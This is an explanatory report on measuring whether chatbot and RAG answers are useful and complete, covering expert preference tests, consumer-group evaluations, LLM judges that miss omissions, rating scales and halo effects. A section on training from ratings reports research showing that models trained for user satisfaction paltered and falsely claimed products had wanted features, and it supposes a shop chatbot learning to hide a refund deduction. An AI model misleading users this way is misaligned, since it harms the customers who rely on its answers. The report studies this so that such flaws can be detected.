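**OpenScholar.** Scientists compared generated answers with 108 written by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who took about an hour on each. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers 70% of the time when the system used GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it used a much smaller model. GPT-4o without retrieval won 31% of its comparisons, and its answers tended to cover too little.

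These results show that experts preferred the generated answers to other experts' answers around 50% to 70% of the time, which Nature Asia (2026) describes as the answers being more helpful. Preference is good evidence of perceived usefulness, but a win shows only that an answer was judged better than one particular expert's, and both could lack the same important study. Sources also need to be checked separately, since GPT-4o on its own won nearly a third of its comparisons even though the researchers found that it invented citations 78–90% of the time.

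**Which?** put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six tools. Google's AI Overviews appeared for only 28 of the questions, so there were 228 answers. Experts marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and Which? combined the marks into an overall score out of 100. Perplexity came first with 71 and Meta AI last with 55.

The published method defines ethical responsibility as giving clear warnings alongside advice, but it doesn't define usefulness, so readers can't tell what a tool had to do to earn its usefulness score. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, Perplexity scored 70% for usefulness, 72% for accuracy and 73% for both relevance and clarity. Because these scores are so close, the usefulness score adds little to what the other three show about Perplexity.

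The experts' comments are more informative than the marks. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin lists incomplete advice as a recurring problem, especially on legal questions where the rules differ between parts of the UK. When the researchers asked about slow broadband, three tools missed that only some providers have signed a voluntary code that lets customers leave without a penalty. Two of them claimed that customers could leave any contract free of charge. Someone who didn't know about the code would have had little reason to question this.

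**Opik** instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then give a score from 0 to 1 with a short explanation. Like Microsoft's relevance score, this combines several possible faults in one number. The judge also has to assess accuracy without seeing any sources.

The scale defines its points mostly with adjectives. A score of 0.8 means "excellent" with minor room for improvement, 0.6 means "good" and 0.4 means "fair". Answer A might well get 0.6, the score for a response that adequately addresses the question. The written explanation could be more useful than the number, but the judge can't mention the 70% rule if it has never seen the policy.

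**SCORE.** Only the specificity score ignores a type of detail if no claim mentions it. Software averages the models' verdicts for each type, then combines the averages with weights of 0.6 for the hazard, 0.2 for the place and 0.1 each for the period and intensity.

Suppose an answer about wildfires has a perfect average for hazard and place, gets half of its intensity details right and never mentions a period. The period's weight of 0.1 drops out:

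specificity = (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) ÷ 0.9 = 0.94

If the answer also gave the correct period, it would score 0.95, a tiny increase for information that might determine when someone has to act. If it gave an unsupported period, the score would fall to 0.85, so a system that is unsure of the period scores higher by leaving it out.

SCORE also measures how much an answer depends on each claim in the retrieved documents. The software removes one claim at a time and recalculates how probable the answer is, using the average probability of its tokens (a geometric mean). For a claim *c*:

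contribution of *c* = confidence in the answer with all claims − confidence in the answer without *c*

If removing the 30-day limit lowers the model's confidence in Answer A from 0.8 to 0.5, that claim contributes 0.3. Removing the 70% rule might leave confidence at 0.8, so its contribution would be 0. That correctly reflects that the answer doesn't use the rule, but the shop's opening hours would also get 0, so the measure doesn't distinguish omitting a decisive claim from omitting an irrelevant one. The 70% rule's contribution could even be negative, if including the rule in the input lowers the model's confidence in an answer that omits it. Shomee and colleagues interpret negative values as a sign that a claim is distracting.

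These calculations need token probabilities, which GPT-4o and Gemini don't provide, so the researchers used smaller open models to estimate them. The results describe how the smaller models would have used the documents, which may differ from how the original system used them.

### Why readers overrate incomplete answers

Someone who doesn't know a fact can't notice that it is missing, but they can easily see whether an answer is clear and well organised. These qualities don't always go together. In a later test, from 2026, Which? put 15 personal finance questions to five tools and had its researchers mark the answers. Three of the five criteria were:

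| Tool | Accuracy | Relevance and usefulness | Clarity and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 67% | 70% |
| Copilot | 66% | 66% | 71% |
| Google AI Overviews | 61% | 64% | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 58% | 58% | 66% |
| Perplexity | 58% | 56% | 68% |

Every tool scored higher for clarity than for accuracy, and Perplexity's gap was ten points. Anyone who judged by clarity would have preferred Perplexity to Google's AI Overviews, which were more accurate and scored higher for relevance and usefulness.

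For every tool, the experts' marks for relevance and usefulness were within three points of their marks for accuracy. Perhaps the accurate answers were also the useful ones, or perhaps an expert who found an error marked the answer down on both. We can't tell from the averages, and Which? made it harder to find out by merging relevance with usefulness. Google also objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative, which is a reasonable concern about small differences between tools.

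Members of the public may be more easily impressed than these experts. In the survey that accompanied the first test, 47% of people who used AI to search the web trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, as did 65% of frequent users.

Length can have a similar effect. Self-RAG's top grade is for a "highly detailed" response, and Opik's factors include depth, so both sets of instructions encourage higher marks for longer answers. Shomee and colleagues note that some benchmarks that compare pairs of answers now adjust for a bias towards wordy ones. Detail often helps, but a rater who can't tell which details matter may give as much credit for the five working days as for the refund rule.

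### What happens when a system learns from ratings

These biases become more serious when developers train a model to get good ratings, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, and training makes the kind of answer they favour more likely. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction affected two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

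The main test is a simulated shop with 1,200 scenarios. An assistant has full or partial information about the features of three products, while the shopper sees only the prices. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating of 5, an increase of 48%. Paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, rose by 57.8%. In one example from the paper, an assistant says a fund has historically had strong returns but leaves out its high risks.

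Outright deception also increased. The researchers looked at how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted:

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model still seemed to have roughly the same information about the products, but it had become less likely to report it when the truth was disappointing.

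To estimate how much misleading language harmed shoppers, Liang and colleagues gave a utility score to the outcome of each decision that evaluators made after talking to the assistant. They then fitted a regression to estimate how much the score changes when an answer contains one kind of misleading language and the other three kinds stay the same. Paltering was associated with a fall in utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. Unverified claims had been about as harmful as paltering before training, but their effect barely changed (−0.58 to −0.53), so paltering became the most harmful of the four.

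This is the strongest evidence here that perceived usefulness can rise while an assistant misleads people more often and more harmfully. But the regression shows an association, and answers with more paltering could have differed in other ways that affected the outcome. The labels are also uncertain, because a language model assigned them. It matched the majority view of human judges in 70–90% of cases, but those judges barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their disagreement weakens confidence in the exact figures, although it also suggests that ordinary readers have trouble recognising misleading language.

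The increases were much smaller on the paper's other tests, where paltering rose by 7.9% across a range of advice scenarios and by 4.1% on political questions. Training a model to please users was especially likely to produce misleading answers in the shop, because shoppers couldn't check what it told them. Most customers who ask a returns chatbot about an unfamiliar policy have similar difficulty checking its answers.

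A conflict of interest can produce some of the same behaviour without further training. When the researchers told assistants to serve both the user and a company, all four kinds of misleading language generally became more common. GPT-4o-mini's paltering rose by 9.7%. The shop's chatbot has a similar conflict, since a customer who knows about the deduction may decide not to buy. If the shop trains the chatbot on satisfaction ratings from the end of each chat, it may well learn to leave out the 70% rule.

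### What a list can't foresee

Ratings are still worth collecting, because a good answer needs more than the right facts. An answer can score 3/3 on strict vital recall even if it puts the refund rule at the end of a long paragraph, but a rater would probably notice that the rule is hard to find.

Raters can also spot problems that nobody thought to list. When researchers at Which? asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to both the free government service and companies that charge high fees. An evaluator writing nuggets for that question would include the free service, and both tools would get credit for mentioning it. Seeing that the extra links made the answers worse required knowing about those companies.

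How well an answer suits the person asking is another quality that is hard to list in advance. In the later Which? test, the researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage. If a tool asked for personal details, they said that the user earned £35,000 and had saved £10,000. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for information including salary and deposit, while the two Google tools initially asked only for salary. A rater can give credit for a well-chosen question and for an answer that uses the reply well.

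These examples support using ratings alongside a list of nuggets. If raters keep giving low marks to answers that contain every vital nugget, the evaluator can read their comments and either add a missing nugget or fix how the system presents its answers.

### Making ratings more reliable

Raters who know the subject are more likely to notice omissions, as the experts at Which? did with the broadband code. But an adviser who handles returns every day may find a confusing answer clear because they already know what it is meant to say. The shop could have an employee judge whether anything important is missing and someone unfamiliar with the policy judge whether the answer is easy to follow.

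The employee should also have the whole policy open while rating, not just the passages the system retrieved. Even experts forget exceptions, and it takes only a moment to compare Answer C with a page that contains the 70% rule.

Finally, each point on the scale needs a description of what happens to the asker. "Good" and "fair" mean different things to different raters, and "complete" is hard to judge without knowing what the answer should contain. The shop could use a scale like this:

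| Grade | Effect on the customer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | They have every vital fact and can find it easily | The three vital facts in two short sentences |
| 4 | They have every vital fact but have to search for it | The same facts in a long, badly ordered reply |
| 3 | They lack a vital fact, but can probably put things right later | Answer B, which omits proof of purchase |
| 2 | They lack a vital fact and could lose money as a result | Answers A and C, which omit the 70% rule |
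| 1 | They learn almost nothing that helps them decide | "Our returns policy covers laptops" |

Unlike strict vital recall, this scale scores Answer B higher than Answer C. Raters will still disagree about some answers, probably most often about neighbouring grades, as Self-RAG reports. If the shop only wants to know which answers to repair first, it can merge grade 1 with 2 and grade 4 with 5, which removes many of those disagreements without hiding the answers that could cost customers money.

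## Using a language model to find what an answer leaves out

The shop can prepare nuggets for its most common questions, but customers will also ask others, and staff can't read every reply. Developers often use an LLM judge to look for omissions. The judge can either answer an open question, such as "Is anything important missing?", or check a list of facts one at a time. Models do badly with the open question, and the methods that have helped most replace it with many small checks.

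### Missing lines in poems and code

Finding an omission can be hard for a model even when it has the complete original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this with poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from each text, gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. A simple program that compares the two texts could get every answer right.

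The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and GPT-4.1 had 49.3%. No model scored above 40% on the software changes. The researchers then retested three of the models on poems with lines from Harry Potter inserted instead of lines deleted. All three scored about 99.5% at finding the added lines, compared with between 30% and 74% at finding missing lines.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention. As a model writes each word, it weights every position in the text it has read and draws most on those with the highest weights. A deleted line, unlike an added one, has no positions in the shortened text for the model to draw on. To test this, the researchers put a "missing line" marker wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2% to 62.1%. This fits the explanation but doesn't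 prove it, since a marker also shows where to look, which would make the task easier for any reader. Markers can't be added to a real answer without already knowing what it lacks.

Current models may well score much higher. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* lists only the original 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier. But Fu and colleagues warn that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can handle omissions in general, because their test involves only deleted lines. A judge reading Answer A has a harder task, because nobody expects the answer to repeat the whole returns policy. The judge has to work out which facts the customer needs and then notice that one of them is missing.

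### Judging whether medical answers are complete

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, gave judges this harder task. Working at Johns Hopkins University, they tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM 70B, a model with extra medical training, on answers to patients' questions. The judges had no source documents. They used three rubrics:

- a three-point scale for how clinically significant the missing content is
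- a five-point scale for how much harm an omission could cause
- a checklist for each question, scored by the share of items the answer meets

The answers came from two datasets. MedExpert has 540 answers, and clinicians recorded what each one left out and how harmful the omissions were. The remaining answers came from 1,281 HealthBench conversations, which come with criteria written by physicians.

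The main measure was AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct flags against false ones. AUC is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen complete answer a better score than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

The judges' AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.66, and on MedExpert none was above 0.56. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

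More detailed rubrics and worked examples made the judges flag more answers, but generally didn't make them better at choosing which ones. When Llama used the five-point scale on HealthBench, adding examples raised the share of incomplete answers it caught from 27% to 68%, but its AUC barely changed, going from 0.65 to 0.64. A developer who tracked only the share caught would have wrongly concluded that the examples made Llama a much better judge. There were exceptions. On the three-point scale, examples raised Llama's AUC from 0.53 to 0.63 but lowered GPT-5 Mini's from 0.64 to 0.58.

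Judges and clinicians also disagreed about what was missing. Where both considered an answer incomplete, the judge fully identified the clinician's concern in 24.6% of cases, partly identified it in 45.2% and missed it in 30.2%. In one case, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge wanted advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Both points sound sensible, but a developer who revised the answer to satisfy the judge would still have left out the clinician's warning. (GPT-5 Mini did the sorting into full, partial and no agreement, so these percentages are approximate.)

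Another weakness of the HealthBench results is that GPT-4.1, rather than a clinician, decided which of the physicians' criteria each answer met, so the results partly measure whether one model agrees with another. This matters most for the checklist, because the judges received the same criteria that GPT-4.1 had used. Their AUCs were between 0.85 and 0.93, but DeLucia and colleagues rightly exclude these scores as circular. On MedExpert, each judge had to write its own checklist from the question, with similar questions as examples. The AUCs there were 0.50 or 0.51, so a checklist is evidently not enough if the model has no source to draw it from.

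### Clinical notes with one fact removed

AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the notes, do have such a source in the transcript. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of scribes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. In their own audit of 565 notes from three commercial products, 31.3% of the notes had at least one confirmed failure. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

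To test whether judges can detect such failures, they made 495 pairs of notes. Each pair had a correct note and a copy with one error. In 293 of the copies, they removed a fact listed on the consultation's fact sheet. In the other 202, they added or altered something.

They then tried eight versions of a judge, one for each combination of three choices: whether to check only that the note's content was supported or also that nothing important was missing, whether to give a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to judge once or eight times. For each version, they measured discrimination, the share of pairs in which the flawed copy got the lower score, with ties counting as half.

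| Error in the copy | Discrimination, across the eight versions |
|---|---|
| Something added or altered | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| A fact removed | 0.50 to 0.63 |

In practice, a judge has only one note and no correct copy to compare it with. The researchers therefore also measured the detection rate (the share of notes with an omission that the judge flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of complete notes that it flags). The version with the best discrimination had a detection rate of 8.3% and a false-alarm rate of 6.5%, which is hardly better than flagging notes at random. Another version flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the complete notes.

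Those judges all used the same GPT model. A Gemini model did better, detecting 19.9% of the notes that had omissions, with a false alarm rate of 2.1%. Its discrimination was still only 0.68 for removed facts, compared with 0.96 for added or altered content.

One of the two methods that Fox and colleagues recommend is their own design, which matters because their company, Composo, sells evaluation tools.

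### Changes that helped little

The prompt's wording made some difference. Composo's production judge had an instruction that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that instruction lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding one to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false alarm rate stayed at 12.1% throughout, which is high if most notes are complete.

The researchers also used an optimiser, a program that has a model rewrite a prompt many times and keeps the versions that score best. One rewritten prompt improved discrimination by 7.3 points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but by only 0.4 points on 47 new ones. Some of the improvement from tuning any judge's prompt is likely to disappear on new examples, so it helps to keep some out of the tuning to measure how much.

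The judges above had to answer almost immediately. Letting one of them reason at length helped more, raising its discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, about halfway to the best method tested. Results from quick judges therefore understate what a reasoning model can do. But the gap between omissions and other errors seemed to grow, because the extra reasoning also helped the judge find added and altered content.

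### Listing the facts before checking them

Fox and colleagues had much better results when they stopped asking whether anything was missing. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the facts that matter clinically. There were about 39 per consultation.
2. Another call removes unsupported and duplicate facts, then grades how serious it would be to omit each of the rest.
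3. A model checks each fact against the note and labels it fully present, partly present or absent. A further check looks again at the facts labelled absent.
4. Software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

Fox and colleagues credit the idea of listing facts first to MED-OMIT, a 2023 method by Schumacher and colleagues for finding omissions in medical summaries. The new experiments add a comparison with judges that answer the open question, and some evidence about why the list works.

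Giving the judge a list of facts accounts for part of the benefit. When the researchers supplied the list but still asked for one overall score, the judge's discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. It reached 0.79 when they asked for a separate verdict on each fact. A question such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" gives the model something definite to search for, and the model can't answer it from a general impression of the note.

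The fourth step also matters because averaging the verdicts instead would miss more omissions. One missing fact among 38 barely changes an average, so complete notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the average detected 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6%.

The second method uses a single prompt with instructions to list the transcript's facts, check each one and then give a score from 0 to 10. The optimiser had produced this prompt in an earlier search. The method performed poorly at first because the model had no room to carry out the instructions. With more room to reason, the model gave nearly all the complete notes a 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower.

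| | Separate steps | One prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, all omissions | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Detection, critical omissions | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 for one call |
| What the developer receives | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |

The rates for the single prompt come from running it three times and taking the majority verdict, which would cost more than one call. (The 24.6% in this table is a detection rate. It is unrelated to DeLucia and colleagues' 24.6%, which is how often judges fully shared a clinician's reasons, and to the 24.6% of cases in which the worst system in Wu and colleagues' benchmark made a potentially severe error.)

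Suppose a shop's chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which lack a vital fact, and the same rates apply. The separate steps would flag about 25 of the 100, along with 24 complete answers. The single prompt would flag about 37, along with 56 complete answers. Both methods would miss most of the incomplete answers, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that an answer is complete.

The separate steps are bad at detecting added or altered content, which the detection rates don't reflect. Their discrimination on such content was only 0.66, because an invented claim doesn't remove any fact from the list. A developer who uses them also needs a groundedness check.

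The rates changed a lot on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. The separate steps detected 51.7% of those 87, with 22.4% false alarms, and the single prompt detected 85.1%, with 44.2% false alarms. Real notes leave out many small things, so far fewer got a perfect 10. Some false alarms may also have been real omissions that the audit missed. After the researchers chose a new cut-off score for these notes, the single prompt detected 32.2%, with 5.2% false alarms. A cut-off that works on test examples therefore needs to be reset for real answers.

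The flags from the separate steps were often informative, though. In 34 of the 45 flagged notes with a confirmed omission, a flag named the same fact the audit had found. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the separate steps and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which result came from which method, and agreed with the separate steps every time. That is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the physician co-wrote the study.

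### When the missing fact appears somewhere else

Both methods fail when a note is missing the main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere. Of the 57 such notes in the test, the separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four.

It is debatable whether anything is missing from these notes, because each one still mentions the deleted information somewhere. In 55 of the 61 cases the researchers built, the surviving mention was under a different heading. For example, the examination section might no longer record a finding that the doctor's conclusions still refer to. Someone who looks only at the examination section would miss the finding, though they would probably learn of it by reading the whole note.

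A long answer about returns could have the same fault. If it promises the customer their money back under "Refunds" but gives the 70% rule only under "Packaging", a check for the rule will find it even though a hurried customer may miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this. The problem hardly arises in a reply of two or three sentences.

### Evidence that points the other way

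People don't seem to find omissions much harder to spot than other errors. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. This suggests that the large gap between how well models detect omissions and factual errors is a weakness of models rather than of reviewing in general. However, this is only one experiment, on a different task, and the physicians missed most errors of both kinds, so it gives little reason to rely on unaided human review. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, also cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions.

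In some studies, language models used as judges agreed closely with people. DeLucia and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and human raters agreed 85% of the time about which chatbot answer was better. But two raters can prefer the same answer without either noticing what it lacks. DeLucia and colleagues also cite a more directly relevant study by Diekmann and colleagues, which found 89% agreement between OpenBioLLM and human annotators on missing content. This is surprising because the same model did little better than chance in DeLucia and colleagues' own tests.

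One possible explanation is chance agreement, which kappa corrects for. For example, in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had small models label whether medical answers recommended tests or a specialist. Two of the models agreed on 97.6% of the answers, but their kappa was 0, because almost every label was "no" and they didn't agree on the exceptions. Across all the treatment labels, average kappa was 0.118. The number of omissions found also depended on which model was judging. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree.

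A study of mental-health chatbots appears to contradict the main finding more directly. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) found in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* that GPT-4o-mini caught 66.7% of omissions but only 9.3% of hallucinations. In one of their examples of an omission, a reply to someone with thoughts of self-harm suggests talking to a friend but doesn't mention a crisis line.

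But GPT-4o-mini caught so many omissions mainly because it flagged so many answers. About half the answers in the sample had an omission, and only 53.8% of its flags were correct, which is barely better than guessing. Hussain and colleagues then had a model rate features of each answer, such as vagueness and professional tone, and trained a classifier to learn which combinations go with omissions. This raised accuracy from 54.7% to 64.5%, but the method's F1 of 0.637 was still lower than the 0.667 that flagging every answer in such a sample would score.

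The strongest evidence for language-model judges comes from studies that give the judge a list to check answers against. In Wu and colleagues' medical benchmark, a judge given a list of rated actions agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. This fits Fox and colleagues' experiments, since the judge never had to work out for itself what might be missing.

### How far the findings apply to other answers

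Most of this evidence is medical, but the basic weakness probably extends beyond medicine. Fu and colleagues found it in poems and code. Fox and colleagues cite non-medical work by Chen and colleagues, in which models reviewing a list of acceptable answers caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times more often than omitted ones.

The detection rates are much less likely to carry over to RAG systems. A clinical note should record most of the important facts in a consultation, whereas an answer to one question should use only a small part of the retrieved documents. For a RAG system, the first step therefore has to select facts that the documents support and that matter to the question. This makes the list of facts harder to write when the documents are long and the question is vague.

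Checking a three-sentence reply against a returns policy with five facts should be easier than checking a full clinical note against a consultation with 39. None of these studies tested such a case, so the shop would have to measure its own rates. For questions with no source documents, which include most questions patients ask a general chatbot, DeLucia and colleagues' discouraging results are the better guide.

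### A procedure for checking answers

The shop could check its chatbot's replies as follows:

1. Use the nugget list for the question if staff have already approved one. Otherwise, give a model the question and the current policy, without the chatbot's answer, and have it list the facts a customer might need. Require a quotation from the policy for each. Search the whole policy, not just the passages the chatbot retrieved.
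2. Have a second call remove duplicates and unsupported facts, then mark the vital ones by the same test as for the nugget list.
3. Ask about each vital fact separately: does the answer state it fully, partly or not at all? Require a quotation from the answer whenever the verdict is "fully" or "partly".
4. Flag the answer if any vital fact is absent or only partly stated, and report which one. Don't average the verdicts.
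5. Run a separate groundedness check for false or unsupported claims.

Before relying on the flags, the shop should collect some complete answers and make a copy of each with one vital fact removed. Running the procedure on both sets gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Staff should then read a random sample of real answers, including some without flags, to check whether the rates are similar there. They should repeat the test whenever the judge model or its prompt changes. Running it with a second model will show how much the results depend on the first.

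For Answer C, the model finds the 30-day limit and the proof of purchase but can't quote anything about opened boxes. The developer receives the flag "missing: 70% refund if opened" and the policy sentence that the chatbot should have used.

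## Checking that the scores are separate and deciding how to combine them

Once the shop scores its chatbot's answers for usefulness as well as groundedness, factuality and relevance, it needs to check whether the usefulness score adds information. If the judge gives every well-sourced answer a high usefulness grade, that grade only repeats the groundedness score. If the scores do differ, the shop has to decide what to do with an answer that does well on one and badly on another.

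### What correlations can show

One way to check that the scores are separate is to score a few hundred answers for usefulness, factuality and relevance, then measure how closely usefulness correlates with the other two. The square of the correlation between two scores is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for.

The best-known figures of this kind come from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for training reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. About 1,000 annotators rated 21,362 answers on five attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4, and at least three people rated each answer.

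| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.060 |

Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so correctness accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness (0.943²), and the helpfulness ratings add little information to the correctness ratings. In an earlier version of the dataset, the correlation was 0.853. Wang and colleagues think it rose because the newer answers were nearly all coherent, so they differed mainly in correctness.

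Another possible reason is how the annotation guidelines define the two attributes. The full name for correctness is "Correctness/Completeness", and an answer gets the top mark only if it leaves out no necessary details. Answer A would therefore lose marks for correctness even though every claim in it is true. The guidelines also describe helpfulness as an overall quality rating. Because these definitions overlap so much, the two scores could hardly vary independently, so the 0.943 correlation is weak evidence that usefulness and factuality are the same thing.

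A low correlation can mislead too. Two noisy scores will correlate weakly even if they measure the same quality. If their errors are independent:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between answers rather than chance. If both scores have a reliability of 0.5, their correlation can't exceed 0.5. The shop should therefore have some answers rated twice to measure reliability before it treats a low correlation as evidence that the scores are separate. It also needs answers whose scores vary. In HelpSteer2, coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left little room for it to vary with other scores.

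### When one quality colours another

Scores can also correlate because the rater forms a general impression and marks everything to match, which psychologists call the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Thorndike's 1920 work and describes a simple test for it. A model rates one attribute, then rates it again after reading a favourable or unfavourable description of an unrelated attribute. If the rating shifts in the direction of the description, that is a halo effect. The shop could tell its judge that Answer A cites its sources carefully and see whether the usefulness grade goes up, even though the answer still doesn't tell the customer about the deduction.

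*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found signs of the problem in GPT-3.5. When GPT-3.5 rated summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency, most of its scores on the four qualities correlated with one another much more than human experts' scores did. Its ratings of one quality sometimes matched the experts' ratings of a different quality better than the experts' ratings of the same quality. Its explanations of fluency scores also included comments on other qualities. GPT-4 had similar problems.

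*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of LLM judges, describes this as a doubt about discriminant validity, the requirement that measures of different things give different results. It also cites evidence that models apply an implicit version of a criterion rather than the one defined in the prompt. Even a careful definition of usefulness therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge applies it.

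Human raters show halo effects too, and on some tasks theirs may be stronger. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares LLM judges with human raters on school essays. According to the paper, raw correlations between traits don't prove a halo effect, because good writers tend to be good at several things at once. The better measure is the correlation that remains after a statistical model accounts for each essay's quality. On one set of essays, this residual halo had a median of 0.19 for the LLM judges, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another set, the median was 0.37 for the LLM judges, against 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters.

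An earlier comparison in the same research, which used different essays and scales for people and models, had given the opposite result. The measure also depends on the statistical set-up. The same human raters had values between 0 and 0.26 when the researchers analysed them alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when they analysed them together with the models. A halo figure from one study is therefore not a useful benchmark for another.

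The usual precaution is to have the judge assess each criterion in a separate call, so that its groundedness grade isn't in its context when it grades usefulness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main tests for that reason. This requires more calls, and it can't remove a halo effect that comes from the answer itself, such as one caused by confident, polished prose.

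Asking the judge for an overall verdict after the separate scores is also risky. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges' own scores on the criteria could explain 74% of the variation in their overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, but only 10% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The rest came from something outside the rubric, or from chance. If the shop wants a single number, it is safer to calculate it from the separate scores with a formula that everyone can read.

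### Changing one quality at a time

A paired test can distinguish a halo effect from qualities that really do go together, which correlations can't do. It works because the evaluator knows exactly what differs between the two versions. Suppose the shop starts with this answer: "You can return a laptop within 30 days with proof of purchase. If you have opened it, we refund 70% of the price." The shop makes one change at a time and predicts how it should affect each score.

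| Change | Groundedness | Factuality | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the refund rule from the answer | Same | Same | Same | Falls |
| Delete the refund rule from the documents, but not the answer | Falls | Same | Same | Same |
| Add a true, supported sentence about phone repairs | Same | Same | Falls | Same, or slightly lower |
| Change 70% to 90% | Falls | Falls | Same | Falls |
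| Reword the answer without changing any fact | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The first two rows are the most informative. If removing the rule from the answer lowers groundedness, or removing it only from the documents lowers usefulness, the judge is confusing the two scores. The 90% row shows that separate scores needn't be independent. An answer that leads a customer to expect £900 when they will get £700 is less useful because it is false, so some factual errors should lower the usefulness score.

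Wanner and colleagues made the first of these changes on a large scale by removing key facts from answers. Hu and colleagues tested a wider range, with 18 kinds of edit that each target one quality. For example, they made a summary less informative by deleting a sentence saying that someone will phone a friend after work. They applied the edits to 1,000 texts and checked whether the score for the target quality dropped clearly while the scores for unrelated qualities stayed the same. Even GPT-4 confused some of the qualities.

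Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give the two results names and formulas:

invariance = share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

One study tested seven judges in four subject areas on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. An irrelevant edit to a claim might change the word order, while a relevant one might turn "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. Human annotators, rather than a model, decided whether each edit made a claim go too far. At comparable settings, the judges' invariance to irrelevant edits was 0.945, but their sensitivity to relevant ones was only 0.319, meaning they missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered.

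Most research on judges has measured only invariance, for example by checking whether a verdict stays the same when the format changes. A judge that never changes its verdict passes this test but misses real differences between answers. It has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while a judge that reacts to every edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both average 0.5, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting the two numbers side by side.

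The judges' sensitivity was also 0.121 higher for claims that had come to cover more situations than for claims that had become more confident. A single sensitivity figure can hide this kind of weakness, so the shop should calculate sensitivity separately for each kind of omission. A judge that detects a missing deadline may still overlook a missing deduction.

This test is needed even when a judge agrees with human labels, because a judge could match some human labels fairly often for the wrong reasons. In five public datasets for evaluating judges, a simple program that looked only at surface features of the two texts, such as length, reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels.

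### Are well-supported answers less useful?

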